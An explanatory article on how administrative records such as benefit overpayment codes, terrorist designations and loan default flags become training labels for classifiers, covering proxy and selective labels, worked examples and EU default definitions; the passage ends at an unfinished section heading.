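# Official Categories as Training Labels: What Classifiers Learn from Legal and Administrative Records

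## How an official record becomes a training label

Governments, banks and online platforms sort people and events into categories as part of their ordinary work. A lender marks a loan as in default because it has to account for its losses, a benefits office marks a claim as wrong because it wants its money back, and a ministry puts an organisation on a list of terrorist groups. Later, a developer who wants software to predict such outcomes uses thousands of these existing entries as the correct answers from which the software learns. An official label is a training label taken from a record that a law, agency or institution made for another purpose.

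The software is usually a classifier, a program that takes a description of a case and returns a category. Developers build most classifiers by supervised learning. They collect past cases, each with some facts (the inputs) and an answer (the label). In course notes from McGill University, the dataset is a set of pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), for i from 1 to n, and the goal is to learn a function f that maps the x values to the y values. For a benefits office, xᵢ might hold the claimant's age, rent, household size and number of recent moves, while yᵢ is 1 if the office marked the claim as wrong and 0 if it did not. Training adjusts the numbers inside f until f(xᵢ) comes close to yᵢ across the past cases. The model picks up whatever patterns connect the inputs with the labels, so nobody has to write down what makes a claim wrong.

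A model could do well on past cases by memorising them, so developers hold some back. University College Cork's *Supervised Learning* slides describe shuffling the dataset, training on the first 80%, say, and testing on the rest. The model gives an answer for each held-out case, and the developer counts how often that answer matches the label. But the held-out labels come from the same records as the training labels. If the office wrongly marked one type of claim for years, the mistakes appear in both parts of the data, and a model that reproduces them scores well. A test accuracy of 95% means that the model agreed with the office on 95% of the held-out cases. Developers treat the labels as correct in both training and testing and call them the ground truth, but the test cannot show whether they are correct.

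### Constructs and proxy labels

An institution's records often don't contain what it wants to detect. It may want to find dishonest claimants or dangerous travellers, but its databases record only what officials did or counted. The condition that developers want the model to detect is called the construct, and a recorded label that stands in for it is called a proxy label.

*Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital team that wants to find patients with high "healthcare need" and may train its model to predict the cost of their care. Cost goes up with need, but a patient who is very ill and cannot get to a clinic costs little. The way developers talk can hide this substitution. The paper discusses Mussgnug's argument that people who estimate poverty from satellite images tend to say they are "predicting poverty" when they are measuring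 it. Once they treat the task as prediction, they ask how accurate the model is and overlook whether the label captures poverty.

Some official labels record the outcome of interest itself rather than a proxy for it. If a lender wants to predict which loans will fall 90 days behind and trains a classifier on which past loans did, the label matches what the lender wants to predict. The same label becomes a proxy when someone at the lender treats the classifier's score as a measure of the borrower's honesty.

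### One claim, from rule to column

In an invented country, a claimant named Irena receives a rent supplement. The law requires claimants to report any rise in household income within 30 days and lets the benefits office recover whatever it overpays in the meantime. In March, her son starts working irregular shifts at a warehouse. She phones the office in April to ask whether his pay counts, gets no clear answer, and sends in his payslips in May.

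The legal rule already leaves out the claimant's motive. It depends on the date of the report, so it applies equally to a claimant who hid the income and one who misunderstood the form. This may be a good rule for recovering money, which does not require anyone to look into motives.

A caseworker then has to decide whether the April call counted as a report. She thinks it probably did not, because there is no note of the amount. The ordinary civil standard of proof requires a breach to be more likely than not, and she is perhaps 60% sure there was one. Her letter to Irena gives her reasons and mentions the call, but the decision has to be either breach or no breach, and she decides there was a breach.

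To close the file, the official selects code 14, "overpayment, failure to report", from a menu. The reasons for the decision and the doubt about it appear only in the letter, which the system stores as a scanned image. Nobody records the standard of proof, because everyone in the office knows it.

Three years on, a developer writes a query. It selects all closed claims and applies a rule of its own:

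yᵢ = 1 if the code is between 10 and 19, and yᵢ = 0 otherwise.

Codes 10 to 19 cover every kind of overpayment that the office attributes to the claimant, so Irena's code 14 is grouped with code 17, "forged documents". Some code 17 cases followed a criminal conviction, which requires a much higher standard of proof. Irena appealed and won, but nobody at the office changed her code. The tribunal keeps its results in a separate system, which the query does not cover.

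The model receives a column of ones and zeros in which Irena is a 1. Her neighbour, whose claim no one ever reviewed, is a 0. Researchers call this problem selective labels. If the developer then heads the column "fraud", that name introduces a construct that came from neither the law nor the caseworker.

Real datasets lose uncertainty in much the same way. *Position* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, describes a popular practice dataset of mushrooms labelled from an Audubon Society field guide. The guide had some species of unknown edibility. Whoever prepared the data put these in the poisonous class, and no record survives of which ones they were. That choice was sensible for deciding what to eat, but it adds an unknown number of false positives for anyone studying which features are associated with poison. Högberg and colleagues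 point out that nobody knows how many published results would have changed if the unknown class had been kept separate.

### Four kinds of official label

The code in Irena's file records a finding. Other official labels come from quite different acts, and they go wrong in different ways.

| What the official act does | Example | What would make the label itself wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applies a threshold | A loan is 90 days late | A miscounted day, or a payment credited to the wrong account |
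| Makes a finding | A benefit claim was wrong | The facts were not as the caseworker believed |
| Records a suspicion | A bank reports a customer to the authorities | The bank never made the report, or named the wrong customer |
| Creates a status | A government designates a group as terrorist | A defect in the act, such as an official without the power to designate |

The last row looks odd because we expect a label to describe something that already existed. In *How To Do Things with Words* (1962), the philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished giving a verdict on evidence from exercising a power, which he called "a decision that something is to be so". In *Human Social Reality and Language*, Searle calls utterances of the second kind declarations when they make something true by representing it as true, as when a government declares war. Designation works the same way, because a group is designated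 by the competent authority's act of designating it.

An official status depends on the authority of whoever declares it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* explains that a person who tries to name a ship without the authority to do so has not named it, and that a speaker can sometimes withdraw an act later, though this does not change the past. Delisting, the formal act that removes a name from an official list, is such a withdrawal. A status label therefore has a start date and sometimes an end date, and a group's label can change from 0 to 1 overnight even if the group has done nothing in between.

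A designation can still rest on a mistake. Designating a group puts it on the list but does not make it violent. Officials presumably concluded beforehand, on some evidence, that the group was violent, and they can be wrong about that. Austin noted that awards rest on verdicts. The status is the correct label for a model that learns to predict the status, but it is only a proxy if the developers want the model to detect violence.

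The table simplifies findings, which also change a person's position. In Austin's example, when an umpire gives a batsman out, the batsman is out, but the call is also a judgment that may be incorrect. Similarly, Irena owed the money once the caseworker decided that she did, though the decision could still be wrong. The appeal result matters so much for a finding because a successful appeal may show that the label was false from the start, whereas a delisting may mean only that circumstances have changed.

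Thresholds are partly constructed too. Counting 90 days is arithmetic, but a rule makes 90 days count as "default". Searle's formula for such rules is "X counts as Y in context C", and a lender in another context might well use a different X. A record of suspicion establishes less. A bank that files a report has said that something looked wrong, but it has not decided that a crime took place, so the label "reported" is accurate even though the customer may be entirely innocent.

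### Fitting the target to the available data

Guerdan, Saxena and their co-authors interviewed fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare, between September and December 2023. They found that developers mostly started with a label and then looked for a construct it could measure. In sessions of about an hour, each interviewee first talked through a past project. The interviewer then asked them to choose a target for a hypothetical model that would find patients with high "medical acuity" or students "academically at-risk", given a fixed set of recorded outcomes. After the first answers, the interviewer showed plots of how well models predicted each outcome and asked again.

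The interviewees started from the data they had and worked back towards the concept. Guerdan and colleagues call this bricolage, the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's term for making do with the materials at hand. They found that data scientists did this in five ways: borrowing a target from an earlier project (piggybacking), combining several outcomes into one (composing), replacing an outcome that did not work (swapping), using an outcome that was easy to obtain and checking it against a better but scarcer one (bridging), or gradually adjusting a definition (refining). The data scientists judged the results on five criteria: validity (how well the target captures the concept), predictive performance, simplicity, the resources a target requires, and how easily it carries over to other places.

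Several interviewees had hard cut-offs for predictive performance but were much more flexible about validity. One would go ahead with a project only if the model reached 0.7 on a standard measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. A researcher working on complications of diabetes first tried to predict a heart condition, found it hard, and switched to kidney function, even though some of the model's inputs were closely related to how the kidney outcome was defined. The researcher's aim was to demonstrate a method, and they said that clinical use would have called for more caution.

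An agency choosing between two codes in its database would be similarly tempted to pick the more predictable one. This is particularly worrying for official labels, because a code can be predictable simply because caseworkers apply it by habit to the same sort of claimant.

But some of the improvisation was careful. A data scientist in veterinary health worked with a vet to define animal diseases over 20 to 30 rounds of revision, reading clinical notes to find cases that the current definition got wrong, and accepted that about 10% would stay mislabelled. Another data scientist dropped a model that had accurately predicted test results for coeliac disease. Its accuracy figures showed no problem, but the patients with test results were those who already looked ill to a doctor, and the clinic wanted to run the model on everybody.

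Guerdan and colleagues suggest that teams who work this way set a minimum standard for each criterion before they begin, so that validity does not decline slightly with every revision. They do not want to ban the practice. They studied a small group recruited through their own professional networks, and no one in it worked on tax, credit or policing, so their evidence can't be used to estimate how often a tax authority swaps one label for another. The basic situation is still similar, since developers in both settings inherit data fields that somebody else designed for another purpose.

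### Constructed, but not arbitrary

Research on how bureaucratic categories come about predates the current interest in training data. In *Sorting Things Out*, Bowker and Star (1999) define a classification system as a set of boxes into which people put things to do bureaucratic or scientific work. Much of their book concerns the international classification of diseases, which officials use to code causes of death. English tables for 1650 list seven people who starved. By 1930 the international coding treated a starved adult as a misfortune and a starved child as a homicide. The two causes of death are physically alike, but the later coders added a view about who is responsible for a child. Bowker and Star argue that every category favours one point of view and silences another, and that this is inescapable and not in itself bad.

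Florian Jaton brought this line of thought to machine learning in *We get the algorithms of our ground truths* (2017), which follows a group building an image-processing algorithm. The group's problem was itself the product of long collective work, which also produced a database of inputs and desired outputs. The group used this database both to shape the algorithm and to evaluate it. On this view, an algorithm retrieves the outputs that people settled on when they defined the problem.

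Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff argue that every ground truth is constructed, even one that consists of instrument readings. Somebody decides where, when and whom to observe, which features to record, who defines the set of labels and who applies them. Different decisions would have produced a different ground truth. They conclude that a model's reliability is "situated", meaning that it holds in a particular context and can't be assumed elsewhere.

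Some sets of labels suit a purpose better than others, even if the choice is partly arbitrary. Jaton's later essay, *Ground Truths Are Human Constructions*, calls ground truths "limited and arbitrary", and Högberg and colleagues accept that the process is arbitrary to some degree, but their best example shows why the choice still matters. Researchers trained a model to sort the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain, and it reached 74% accuracy. They then merged the types into 5 broader classes, and a new model reached 92%. Högberg and colleagues say that neither ground truth is the right one until we know the use. To choose a rover's landing site, planners have to decide which distinctions they need and how far they must be able to trust the answer. If a rover would get stuck on one kind of ground but not another, merging the two is a mistake, even if it raises accuracy. The labels also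 have to match the terrain, so labelling a patch of sand "bedrock" is an error under either scheme.

Official labels can be checked in the same two ways. Lawmakers could have given Irena 60 days instead of 30, but once they set the deadline, whether she met it was a matter of fact. And a set of codes that works well for recovering overpayments may work badly for finding fraud, and people can use evidence to argue about whether it does.

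Högberg and colleagues argue that more data, or more kinds of data, might improve performance across contexts but would not remove the problem, because the new data would involve choices as well. They answer the complaint that documenting all these choices is a burden by saying that the work is necessary if anyone is to use the labels appropriately. They especially want a critical review when a dataset comes from existing records, such as a census or medical files. They note that two hospitals may use the same label somewhat differently for organisational reasons. The review is harder when the people who made the records are no longer available to explain them.

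## What a classifier learns from an official label

Irena's neighbour, whose claim no one reviewed, went into the dataset as a 0. So did the claimants whom the office investigated and cleared. Training treats both kinds of 0 identically, so the model's estimates depend on which claims the office investigated as well as on what claimants did.

Most classifiers produce a score between 0 and 1 before anyone turns it into a yes or no. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss, a penalty for scores that are far from the labels. If 5% of past claimants with the same inputs x have the label 1, and the model gives each of them the score p, their average squared error is 0.05(1 − p)² + 0.95p², which is smallest at p = 0.05. Log loss, the other common penalty, is also smallest there. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the score therefore approaches P(L=1|x), the probability that a case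 with inputs x has the official label, whether or not that equals the probability of fraud.

For an agency that investigates some people and records a finding against some of those, the label probability is

P(L=1|x) = i(x)[r(x)s + (1 − r(x))f].

Here i(x) is the chance that the agency investigates someone with inputs x, and r(x) is the share of those investigated who did something wrong. The chance that an investigation detects real wrongdoing is s, and the chance that it ends in a false finding against an innocent person is f. Everyone without a finding is labeled 0. The formula does not include the construct, which is how common wrongdoing is among all people with inputs x. The closest term is r(x), but it covers only the people officials chose to investigate.

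### Two groups with the same conduct

Suppose groups A and B have 10,000 people each, and 10% of each group has done something wrong. Investigators detect 90% of the wrongdoers they investigate (s = 0.9) and make false findings against 5% of the innocent people they investigate (f = 0.05). In A they investigate 40% of people, chosen at random. In B they investigate 10%, all on strong suspicion, and 30% of those are wrongdoers.

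| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real wrongdoers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People investigated | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Real wrongdoers among them | 400 | 300 |
| Correct findings | 360 | 270 |
| False findings | 180 | 35 |
| Label rate if everyone else counts as 0 | 5.4% | 3.05% |
| Label rate among investigated people only | 13.5% | 30.5% |

Conduct is the same in groups A and B, but the model rates A as riskier if the developer codes uninvestigated people as negative, and rates B as more than twice as risky as A if the developer drops them. The ratings differ even though neither choice is a programming error.

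The first choice is common in medicine. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, note that many models for predicting sepsis take their labels from laboratory tests, so untested patients count as negative by definition. Researchers usually defend this by arguing that a model trained only on tested patients may be of no use for anyone else. That is a fair worry, but labeling untested patients negative creates its own problem if doctors test some groups less than others.

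Someone who knew the error rates could calculate the true rate of wrongdoing from the labels. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) gives a general formula for labels whose error rates depend on x. In group A, a wrongdoer escapes the label 64% of the time and an innocent person receives it 2% of the time. The true rate is then (0.054 − 0.02)/(1 − 0.64 − 0.02), or 10%. The same calculation gives 10% for group B. But to find the 64%, the agency would have to know how many wrongdoers it had missed, and its records don't contain that.

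Random investigation avoids this problem in group A. The 4,000 people investigated there are a fair sample, so the agency needs only s and f to correct their 13.5% to (0.135 − 0.05)/(0.9 − 0.05), which is 10% again. The same correction in B gives 30%. That is the right rate for the people who attracted suspicion, but the agency can infer very little from it about the other 9,000.

The false difference between the groups appears only if the model can tell them apart. If nothing in x separates A from B, the model gives everyone the average label rate of about 4.2%. Chang and colleagues prove a related result for hospital testing. When two groups have the same distribution of inputs, and the same inputs carry the same risk in both, undertesting one group does not make the model perform worse for that group. They think these conditions are unlikely in practice, because inputs often stand in for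 group membership. Adding a postcode to the benefits model could separate A from B, and the model would then fit the labels better but describe people's conduct less accurately. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* challenges the widespread view that developers should give an algorithm all the data they have.

### When a 0 means "unknown"

If false findings never happen (f = 0), a label of 1 guarantees real wrongdoing, while a label of 0 could mean either innocence or a missed case. Researchers call this positive-unlabelled data. *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Elkan and Noto, 2008) gives the example of a database of proteins that carry signals across cell membranes. It listed over 4,000 such proteins and no counterexamples. Biologists could offer only "all other proteins" as counterexamples, and some of those belonged in the database.

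Elkan and Noto assume that every true positive has the same chance, c, of having a label. Write Y = 1 for a case that is really positive. A case can have a label only if it is positive and someone labelled it, so

P(L=1|x) = P(Y=1|x) × c.

A model trained to separate labelled cases from all the others estimates the left-hand side. Its scores are too low by the factor c, but this doesn't change their order because c is constant. An agency that only wants to know which cases to look at first can use the scores as they are.

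To recover actual probabilities, the developer has to estimate c. Elkan and Noto do this by averaging the model's scores over held-out labeled cases. In their simulation, a fifth of the positives had labels, and 20 held-out examples gave an estimate of 0.193 against a true value of 0.2. The derivation assumes that the inputs of a labeled case are enough to establish with certainty that it is positive. This may be nearly true of well-separated points in a simulation, but it is unlikely to hold for benefit claims.

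The ranking fails once a wrongdoer's chance of being labeled varies with x. The constant c becomes a function e(x), and P(L=1|x) = e(x)P(Y=1|x). In the two groups above, a wrongdoer has a 36% chance of being labeled in A and a 27% chance in B. Even without false findings, the label rates are 3.6% and 2.7%. If wrongdoing in B rose from 10% to 12% and the 27% stayed the same, B's label rate would be 3.24%, so the model would still rank B below A even though B had more wrongdoing.

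Positive cases rarely all have the same chance of being labelled in official records. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues, 2026) points out that security blocklists tend to contain well-known types of malicious data and that doctors mostly diagnose diseases they understand well. We can't tell how large the distortion is from the records alone. As *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) explains, an unlabelled case might have a low probability of being positive or a low probability of being labelled, and the data fit both explanations.

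Breaking the tie requires information from outside the labels. Kumagai and colleagues use a confidence for each labelled case, an estimate of the probability that a case with those inputs is positive. Dividing the probability of a label by this confidence gives e(x), and their method then gives more weight to kinds of positive that are seldom labelled. The confidences need not be accurate probabilities as long as they rank the cases correctly. Irena's caseworker had roughly this sort of confidence when she was 60% sure of a breach, but it was not recorded in the database. Recording it would help only to the extent that caseworkers are surer about the kinds of case in which a breach is more likely. The method also assumes, as Elkan and Noto's does, that no negative case has a label, and Irena's successful appeal shows that this is false for the benefits office.

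### Labels that exist only where someone looked

A developer who drops uninvestigated people avoids false zeros but is left with selective labels. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017), which formalised this difficulty, uses the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant returns for the hearing only if the judge released that defendant.

When a human decision determines whether an outcome is observed, the model estimates a narrower quantity than the developer intended. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) writes the intended quantity as P(Y=1|X) and the estimated one as P(Y|X, D=1), where D=1 means that the decision allowed the outcome to be observed. The two are equal if officials chose cases using only information in the model's inputs, because the chosen people are then no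 different from others with the same inputs. If officials also relied on a tone of voice or an anonymous letter, the chosen people differ from the rest in ways the dataset doesn't record.

A larger dataset would not fix this. With ten million people in each group instead of ten thousand, the label rates among investigated people would still be 13.5% for group A and 30.5% for group B, only with smaller margins of error. Those rates would still be misleading about uninvestigated people, of whom 10% in group A and about 7.8% in group B are wrongdoers. The rate is lower in B because investigations based on suspicion have already removed many of its wrongdoers from the uninvestigated population. The model therefore puts B well above A, even though wrongdoing is more common in A among uninvestigated people.

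Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, found a reversal of this kind in acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart that doctors confirm by passing a catheter into the arteries. Some forms show up clearly on an electrocardiogram (ECG), but others can occur with a normal one. A patient with a normal ECG usually gets a catheter only if something else worries the doctor, such as the symptoms or a blood test. Catheterised patients with normal ECGs can therefore have a high rate of disease, and a model given only their ECGs learns to treat a normal result as a warning sign.

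Schubert and colleagues first simulated a shift from random to fully targeted testing, with 70% of the disease invisible to the model. As testing became more targeted, the AUC (the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one) among untested patients fell below 0.5, the level of guessing, and ended at 0.38. They calculated the scores from the simulation's exact probabilities instead of fitting a model to a sample. A developer with unlimited data would get the same scores, so having too few cases cannot explain the failure.

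They then trained three ECG models on catheterised patients from a hospital emergency department. Among those patients, the models predicted who would have a blocked artery opened or bypassed, with AUCs of 0.74 to 0.77. Among untested patients, they predicted serious cardiac events over the next 30 days with AUCs of only 0.38 to 0.48. The outcomes differ because nobody knows the state of an untested patient's arteries, and this could explain some of the drop. But models trained on three kinds of heart attack, using data from a Chinese hospital, reached 0.68 to 0.71 on the same untested patients and 30-day outcome. A model trained on unstable angina, which often leaves the ECG normal, reached 0.31. The different outcome alone would not explain that pattern.

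Statisticians often correct for selection by giving more weight to kinds of cases that officials seldom chose. In Schubert and colleagues' simulations, weights based on the model's own inputs did not prevent the reversal, but weights based on the true chance of testing, which also depended on clinical signs hidden from the model, restored a useful ranking. An agency in the same position would need a record of why its officials chose each case, which more rows of the existing data would not provide.

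Weighting also fails for people whom officials never select. De-Arteaga and colleagues give the example of New Hampshire, where a defendant arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. There are no outcomes to weight for such defendants, so the model's predictions for them are extrapolation. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using the officials' own judgement in these cases. The developer trains a second model to predict the human decision. If it predicts that officials would almost never select a case, the developer adds that case to the training data with the label that the officials implicitly gave it.

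De-Arteaga and colleagues tried this on data from a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which calls to investigate. They used only the first call about each of 47,305 children. On the real data, the method made no difference to overall performance, probably because there were few calls that staff were nearly certain to screen out. On partly artificial data with many such calls, the ordinary model did badly on them, but this showed only when the researchers added those calls to the test set. The method depends on staff being right when they agree. The researchers left for later work the case where staff agree because they share a prejudice, which is the main concern with an official label.

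### Five sources of target variable bias

Missed cases, false findings and selective investigation all make the label differ from what it is meant to measure. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) call any systematic gap between the outcome experts care about and the recorded one "target variable bias", and they trace it to five sources.

*Outcome measurement error* is a systematic difference between the construct and the proxy label. Examples are false findings, undetected wrongdoing and honest mistakes labelled as fraud. This error can affect any model trained on a proxy. The other four sources arise only when the decision the model informs can also change the outcome.

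*Intervention effects* occur when past decisions altered what happened. If the benefits office phones claimants it expects to miss the reporting deadline, some will report in time, and people like them will look low-risk in the data. A model trained on those records could then recommend that the office stop phoning them. *Selective labels* occur when the records contain outcomes only for the decision that was made. *Selection bias* arises when a person's characteristics influenced the past decision, so some groups have too many recorded outcomes and others too few. *Confounding* arises when something outside the data, such as what a caseworker heard on the phone, influenced the decision and is also related to the outcome.

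These five sources build on one another. Selective labels would do limited harm if officials chose cases at random, as they do in group A. In group B, selection increases that harm, and confounding prevents the usual statistical corrections because officials acted on suspicions that no one recorded. The formula at the start of this section covers every source except intervention effects, because it assumes that the agency's actions don't change people's conduct.

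### Why a high test score does not help

Guerdan and colleagues divide model-building into two steps. In the measurement step, developers pick a variable in the data to represent the construct, often without noticing that they have made a choice. In the prediction step, they train a model to predict that variable. Testing on held-out data, which come from the same records as the training data, checks only the prediction step.

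A test can even favour the wrong model. In the example of groups A and B, with uninvestigated people coded as 0, suppose two models use only group membership. The first gives both groups the true figure of 10%, so it cannot rank anyone above anyone else and its AUC is 0.50. The second gives A 5.4% and B 3.05%, and its AUC on held-out labels is about 0.57. A developer who chose by test score would pick the second model, which has learned the pattern of investigations.

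Schubert and colleagues discovered their reversal only because the hospital had also recorded what later happened to patients it never tested.

Where no such outcome exists, Guerdan and colleagues recommend, among other checks, a thought experiment that Chouldechova and others devised for child welfare, which is to imagine an oracle that predicts the proxy label perfectly and consider what concerns remain. An oracle for the benefits office would predict exactly which claimants will receive an overpayment code. It would still give a 0 to every dishonest claimant the office will overlook, so better software could not fix this problem.

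### Testing whether a score predicts the wrong thing

The oracle test depends on somebody thinking of the right objection. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, offers a statistical procedure instead. Discriminant validity is a term from psychology for the requirement that a measure of one thing should not turn out to measure another. A questionnaire for depression, for instance, should not really be detecting anxiety. Coston's test asks whether a model's score predicts acceptable outcomes better than it predicts an outcome that it has no business predicting, such as race. It works as follows:

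1. The analyst names one or more permissible outcomes, each a reasonable proxy for the construct, and one impermissible outcome.
2. On a separate set of cases, the analyst fits a simple curve for each outcome that converts the model's score into a probability of that outcome. This is called Platt scaling. It shows how much information the score holds about each outcome, whatever the developers trained it to predict.
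3. For every person in the evaluation data, the analyst calculates the loss on each outcome.
4. With one permissible outcome, the analyst subtracts its loss from the impermissible outcome's loss for each person and applies a standard test (Wilcoxon's signed-rank test) to see whether the differences tend to be above zero. With several, the analyst ranks the losses within each person, averages the rank of the impermissible outcome, and compares this average with what random shuffling of the losses would produce.
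5. If the impermissible outcome is predicted worse by more than chance would explain, the model passes. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, since the model may be at fault or the sample may be too small.

An analyst who tests several models or impermissible outcomes also has to use a stricter threshold (Holm's correction), because repeated tests make it more likely that a model passes by chance.

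Coston first applied the test to data on American law students. The model used admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether a student's first-year grades would be above the median. The permissible outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed easily when the impermissible outcome was gender, but failed when it was race, because race was the best-predicted of the four outcomes for 91% of students. A second model, which Coston had trained specifically to hide race, also failed. Both models would have appeared to pass without the scaling in step 2.

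The second dataset covers defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom a commercial tool called COMPAS had scored from 1 to 10 for risk of reoffending. The permissible outcome was re-arrest within two years, which Coston chose for illustration while stressing that it is a poor proxy for crime. The scores failed the test against being under 25, with a p-value of about 1. The result against race is unclear. Coston's main text gives a p-value of 0.0255, just above the corrected threshold of 0.025, but an appendix gives a passing value near zero for what appears to be the same comparison.

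A more general problem is that base rates, meaning how common each outcome is, can affect the result. Coston intends the scaling step to prevent this, but one of her checks suggests that it doesn't fully succeed. She reran the law school test with high family income as the impermissible outcome. The score barely predicts income, with an AUC of 0.54 against 0.65 for final grades, but the model still did not pass. Only about 8% of applicants were in the high-income category, so someone who knew nothing about them could give each an 8% chance and have a small loss for the other 92%. The same approach doesn't work for grades, because about half the students have above-median grades. Race is similarly lopsided, since 93% of the students are white, but the concern about race still stands because its AUC is 0.89 and AUC does not depend on how common an outcome is. The COMPAS result for age is harder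 to interpret, because the AUCs for age and re-arrest are almost equal, at 0.69 and 0.70, and far fewer defendants were under 25 than were re-arrested. It would be safer to compare how much the score improves on guessing each outcome's average.

Another weakness of the version with several permissible outcomes is that it relies on an average rank, so a model could pass even if it predicted the impermissible outcome better than one of the permissible ones.

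Coston states explicitly that a pass does not make a model valid. A score could predict re-arrest much better than race and still predict crime poorly. The Broward data also leave out defendants who stayed in jail, so the evaluation has selective labels. The method also requires permissible outcomes that reflect the construct better than the impermissible one does, and these are hard to obtain when an agency has only its own findings. The benefits office could use "was investigated" as the impermissible outcome and the overpayment code as the permissible one. But nobody gets the code without an investigation, so the code is always the rarer of the two. If the office investigates fewer than half of its claimants, that rarity alone would push the model towards a pass.

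## Credit: default as a threshold set by rule

A lender can see more of its customers' conduct than the benefits office could see of Irena's, because its accounts record every missed instalment. But a repayment history is a series of dates and balances, and the training label for each loan must be a single 0 or 1. Someone has to decide when to start tracking a loan, how long to track it, and how late a payment must be to count as default.

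### From a repayment history to one digit

The model's inputs come from before an observation date, and the label comes from after it. For a new applicant, this date is usually the day of the application, but for an existing customer the developer can pick almost any day. In *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling*, Brunholm, Højgaard and colleagues (2026) used records from the Danish lender Nykredit and randomly chose a month-end as each borrower's observation date. They gave the label 1 to borrowers who defaulted within the next 12 months. They included only people with at least a year of loan history, so a bank would need a separate model for newer borrowers.

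Those 12 months are the outcome window. Lenders also use longer ones, often 24 months. *The loss optimisation of loan recovery decision times using forecast cash flows* (2020) explains that a short window can end before problems develop, while a long one may reflect a market and a set of borrowers that have since changed.

The next choice is how many days late counts as default. According to *A procedure for loss-optimising default definitions across simulated credit risk scenarios* (2019), lenders generally set the threshold between 30 and 180 days. Banks commonly used 90 days long before Basel II, the international agreement on bank capital that partly standardised the definition.

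Some developers add a class for borrowers between good and bad. *Banking retail consumer finance data generator* (2011), which describes a program for simulating loan records, labels a borrower observed for at least six months as good if they were never more than one instalment behind and bad if they were ever more than three behind. Most of the rest are "indeterminate", though the paper calls the existence of this class questionable. Developers often leave indeterminate borrowers out of training because they are poor examples of both good and bad borrowers.

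### One portfolio, four default rates

Suppose a lender tracks 1,000 loans for 24 months. Of these, 100 become 30 days late, 40 of those reach 60 days, 25 reach 90, and the lender writes off 15 as losses. Assume for simplicity that all the other late borrowers eventually catch up.

| Event that makes a loan "bad" | Bad loans | Label rate | Bad loans that later catch up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
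| 30 days late | 100 | 10% | 85 |
| 60 days late | 40 | 4% | 25 |
| 90 days late | 25 | 2.5% | 10 |
| Write-off | 15 | 1.5% | 0 |

With a 30-day threshold, most "bad" borrowers pay late but do pay. A freelancer whose clients settle their bills slowly might be five weeks behind every spring, and a model trained on this label would learn to give people like her lower scores. With a 90-day threshold, she counts as good. Counting only write-offs as bad excludes everyone who catches up, but it leaves only 15 positive examples, and the label then depends partly on how soon the lender gives up on collecting.

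Even at 90 days, 10 of the 25 bad borrowers recover. Lenders call this curing, and *Simulation-based optimisation of the timing of loan recovery across different portfolios* (2020) points out that it casts doubt on treating any threshold as a "point of no return".

The label rate also depends on the length of the window. If 15 of the 25 loans reach 90 days past due in the first year and 10 in the second, a 12-month window gives a label rate of 1.5%. The write-off rate over 24 months is also 1.5%, but the two labels don't necessarily mark the same 15 people.

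Dropping the in-between cases can make a model look better than it is. Suppose the developer discards the 75 loans that reached 30 days but not 90. The model ranks a bad loan above a punctual one 90% of the time, but above one of the discarded loans only 60% of the time. Its AUC is 0.90 on the 925 remaining loans, but (900 × 0.9 + 75 × 0.6)/975, or about 0.88, on all 1,000. The lower figure is the relevant one because future borrowers will include people like those 75.

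### The European definition

In the European Union, *Article 178 Default of an obligor*, part of the Capital Requirements Regulation, restricts how a bank can define default when calculating its capital requirements. A borrower is in default if it is more than 90 days past due on any material credit obligation, or if the bank considers it unlikely to pay in full unless the bank takes action such as selling the collateral.

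The word "material" excludes trivial debts. In Latvia, for example, Latvijas Banka's *Regulation on Calculating the Capital Requirement for Credit Risk* generally requires a retail customer's overdue amount to exceed both €100 and 1% of what the customer owes for more than 90 consecutive days to count as a default. A borrower who is €125 behind on a debt of €8,000 exceeds both limits, but one who is €125 behind on €20,000 does not, because the arrears are only 0.6% of the debt. If the first borrower pays €30 on day 85, the arrears drop to €95 and the run of consecutive days ends, so the label can stay at 0 even though the payment has hardly changed the borrower's finances.

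The "unlikely to pay" test requires judgment, so two banks could reach different conclusions about the same person. Guidelines from the European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes detailed rules for EU banks, reduce this disagreement. In the version that Brunholm and colleagues describe, the triggers include bankruptcy, a write-off, and a distressed restructuring that costs the lender at least 1% of the loan's net present value, meaning the value today of the payments still to come. If a bank gives a struggling customer easier terms and the value falls from €10,000 to €9,880, the customer is in default without having missed a payment. In the training data, this customer has the same label, 1, as one who stopped paying three months ago.

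The EBA (2026) amended the guidelines in May and kept the 1% test. The main change concerns non-recourse factoring, where a financier buys a company's unpaid invoices and bears the loss if the customers don't pay. Some late invoices count as only technically past due, and the EBA extended the limit for this treatment from 30 days to 90. The new version has applied since 19 October 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA publishes official translation of amended guidelines* (2026). Training data from before and after that date may therefore use two definitions of default for the same kind of customer.

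### When a payment pause changes the record

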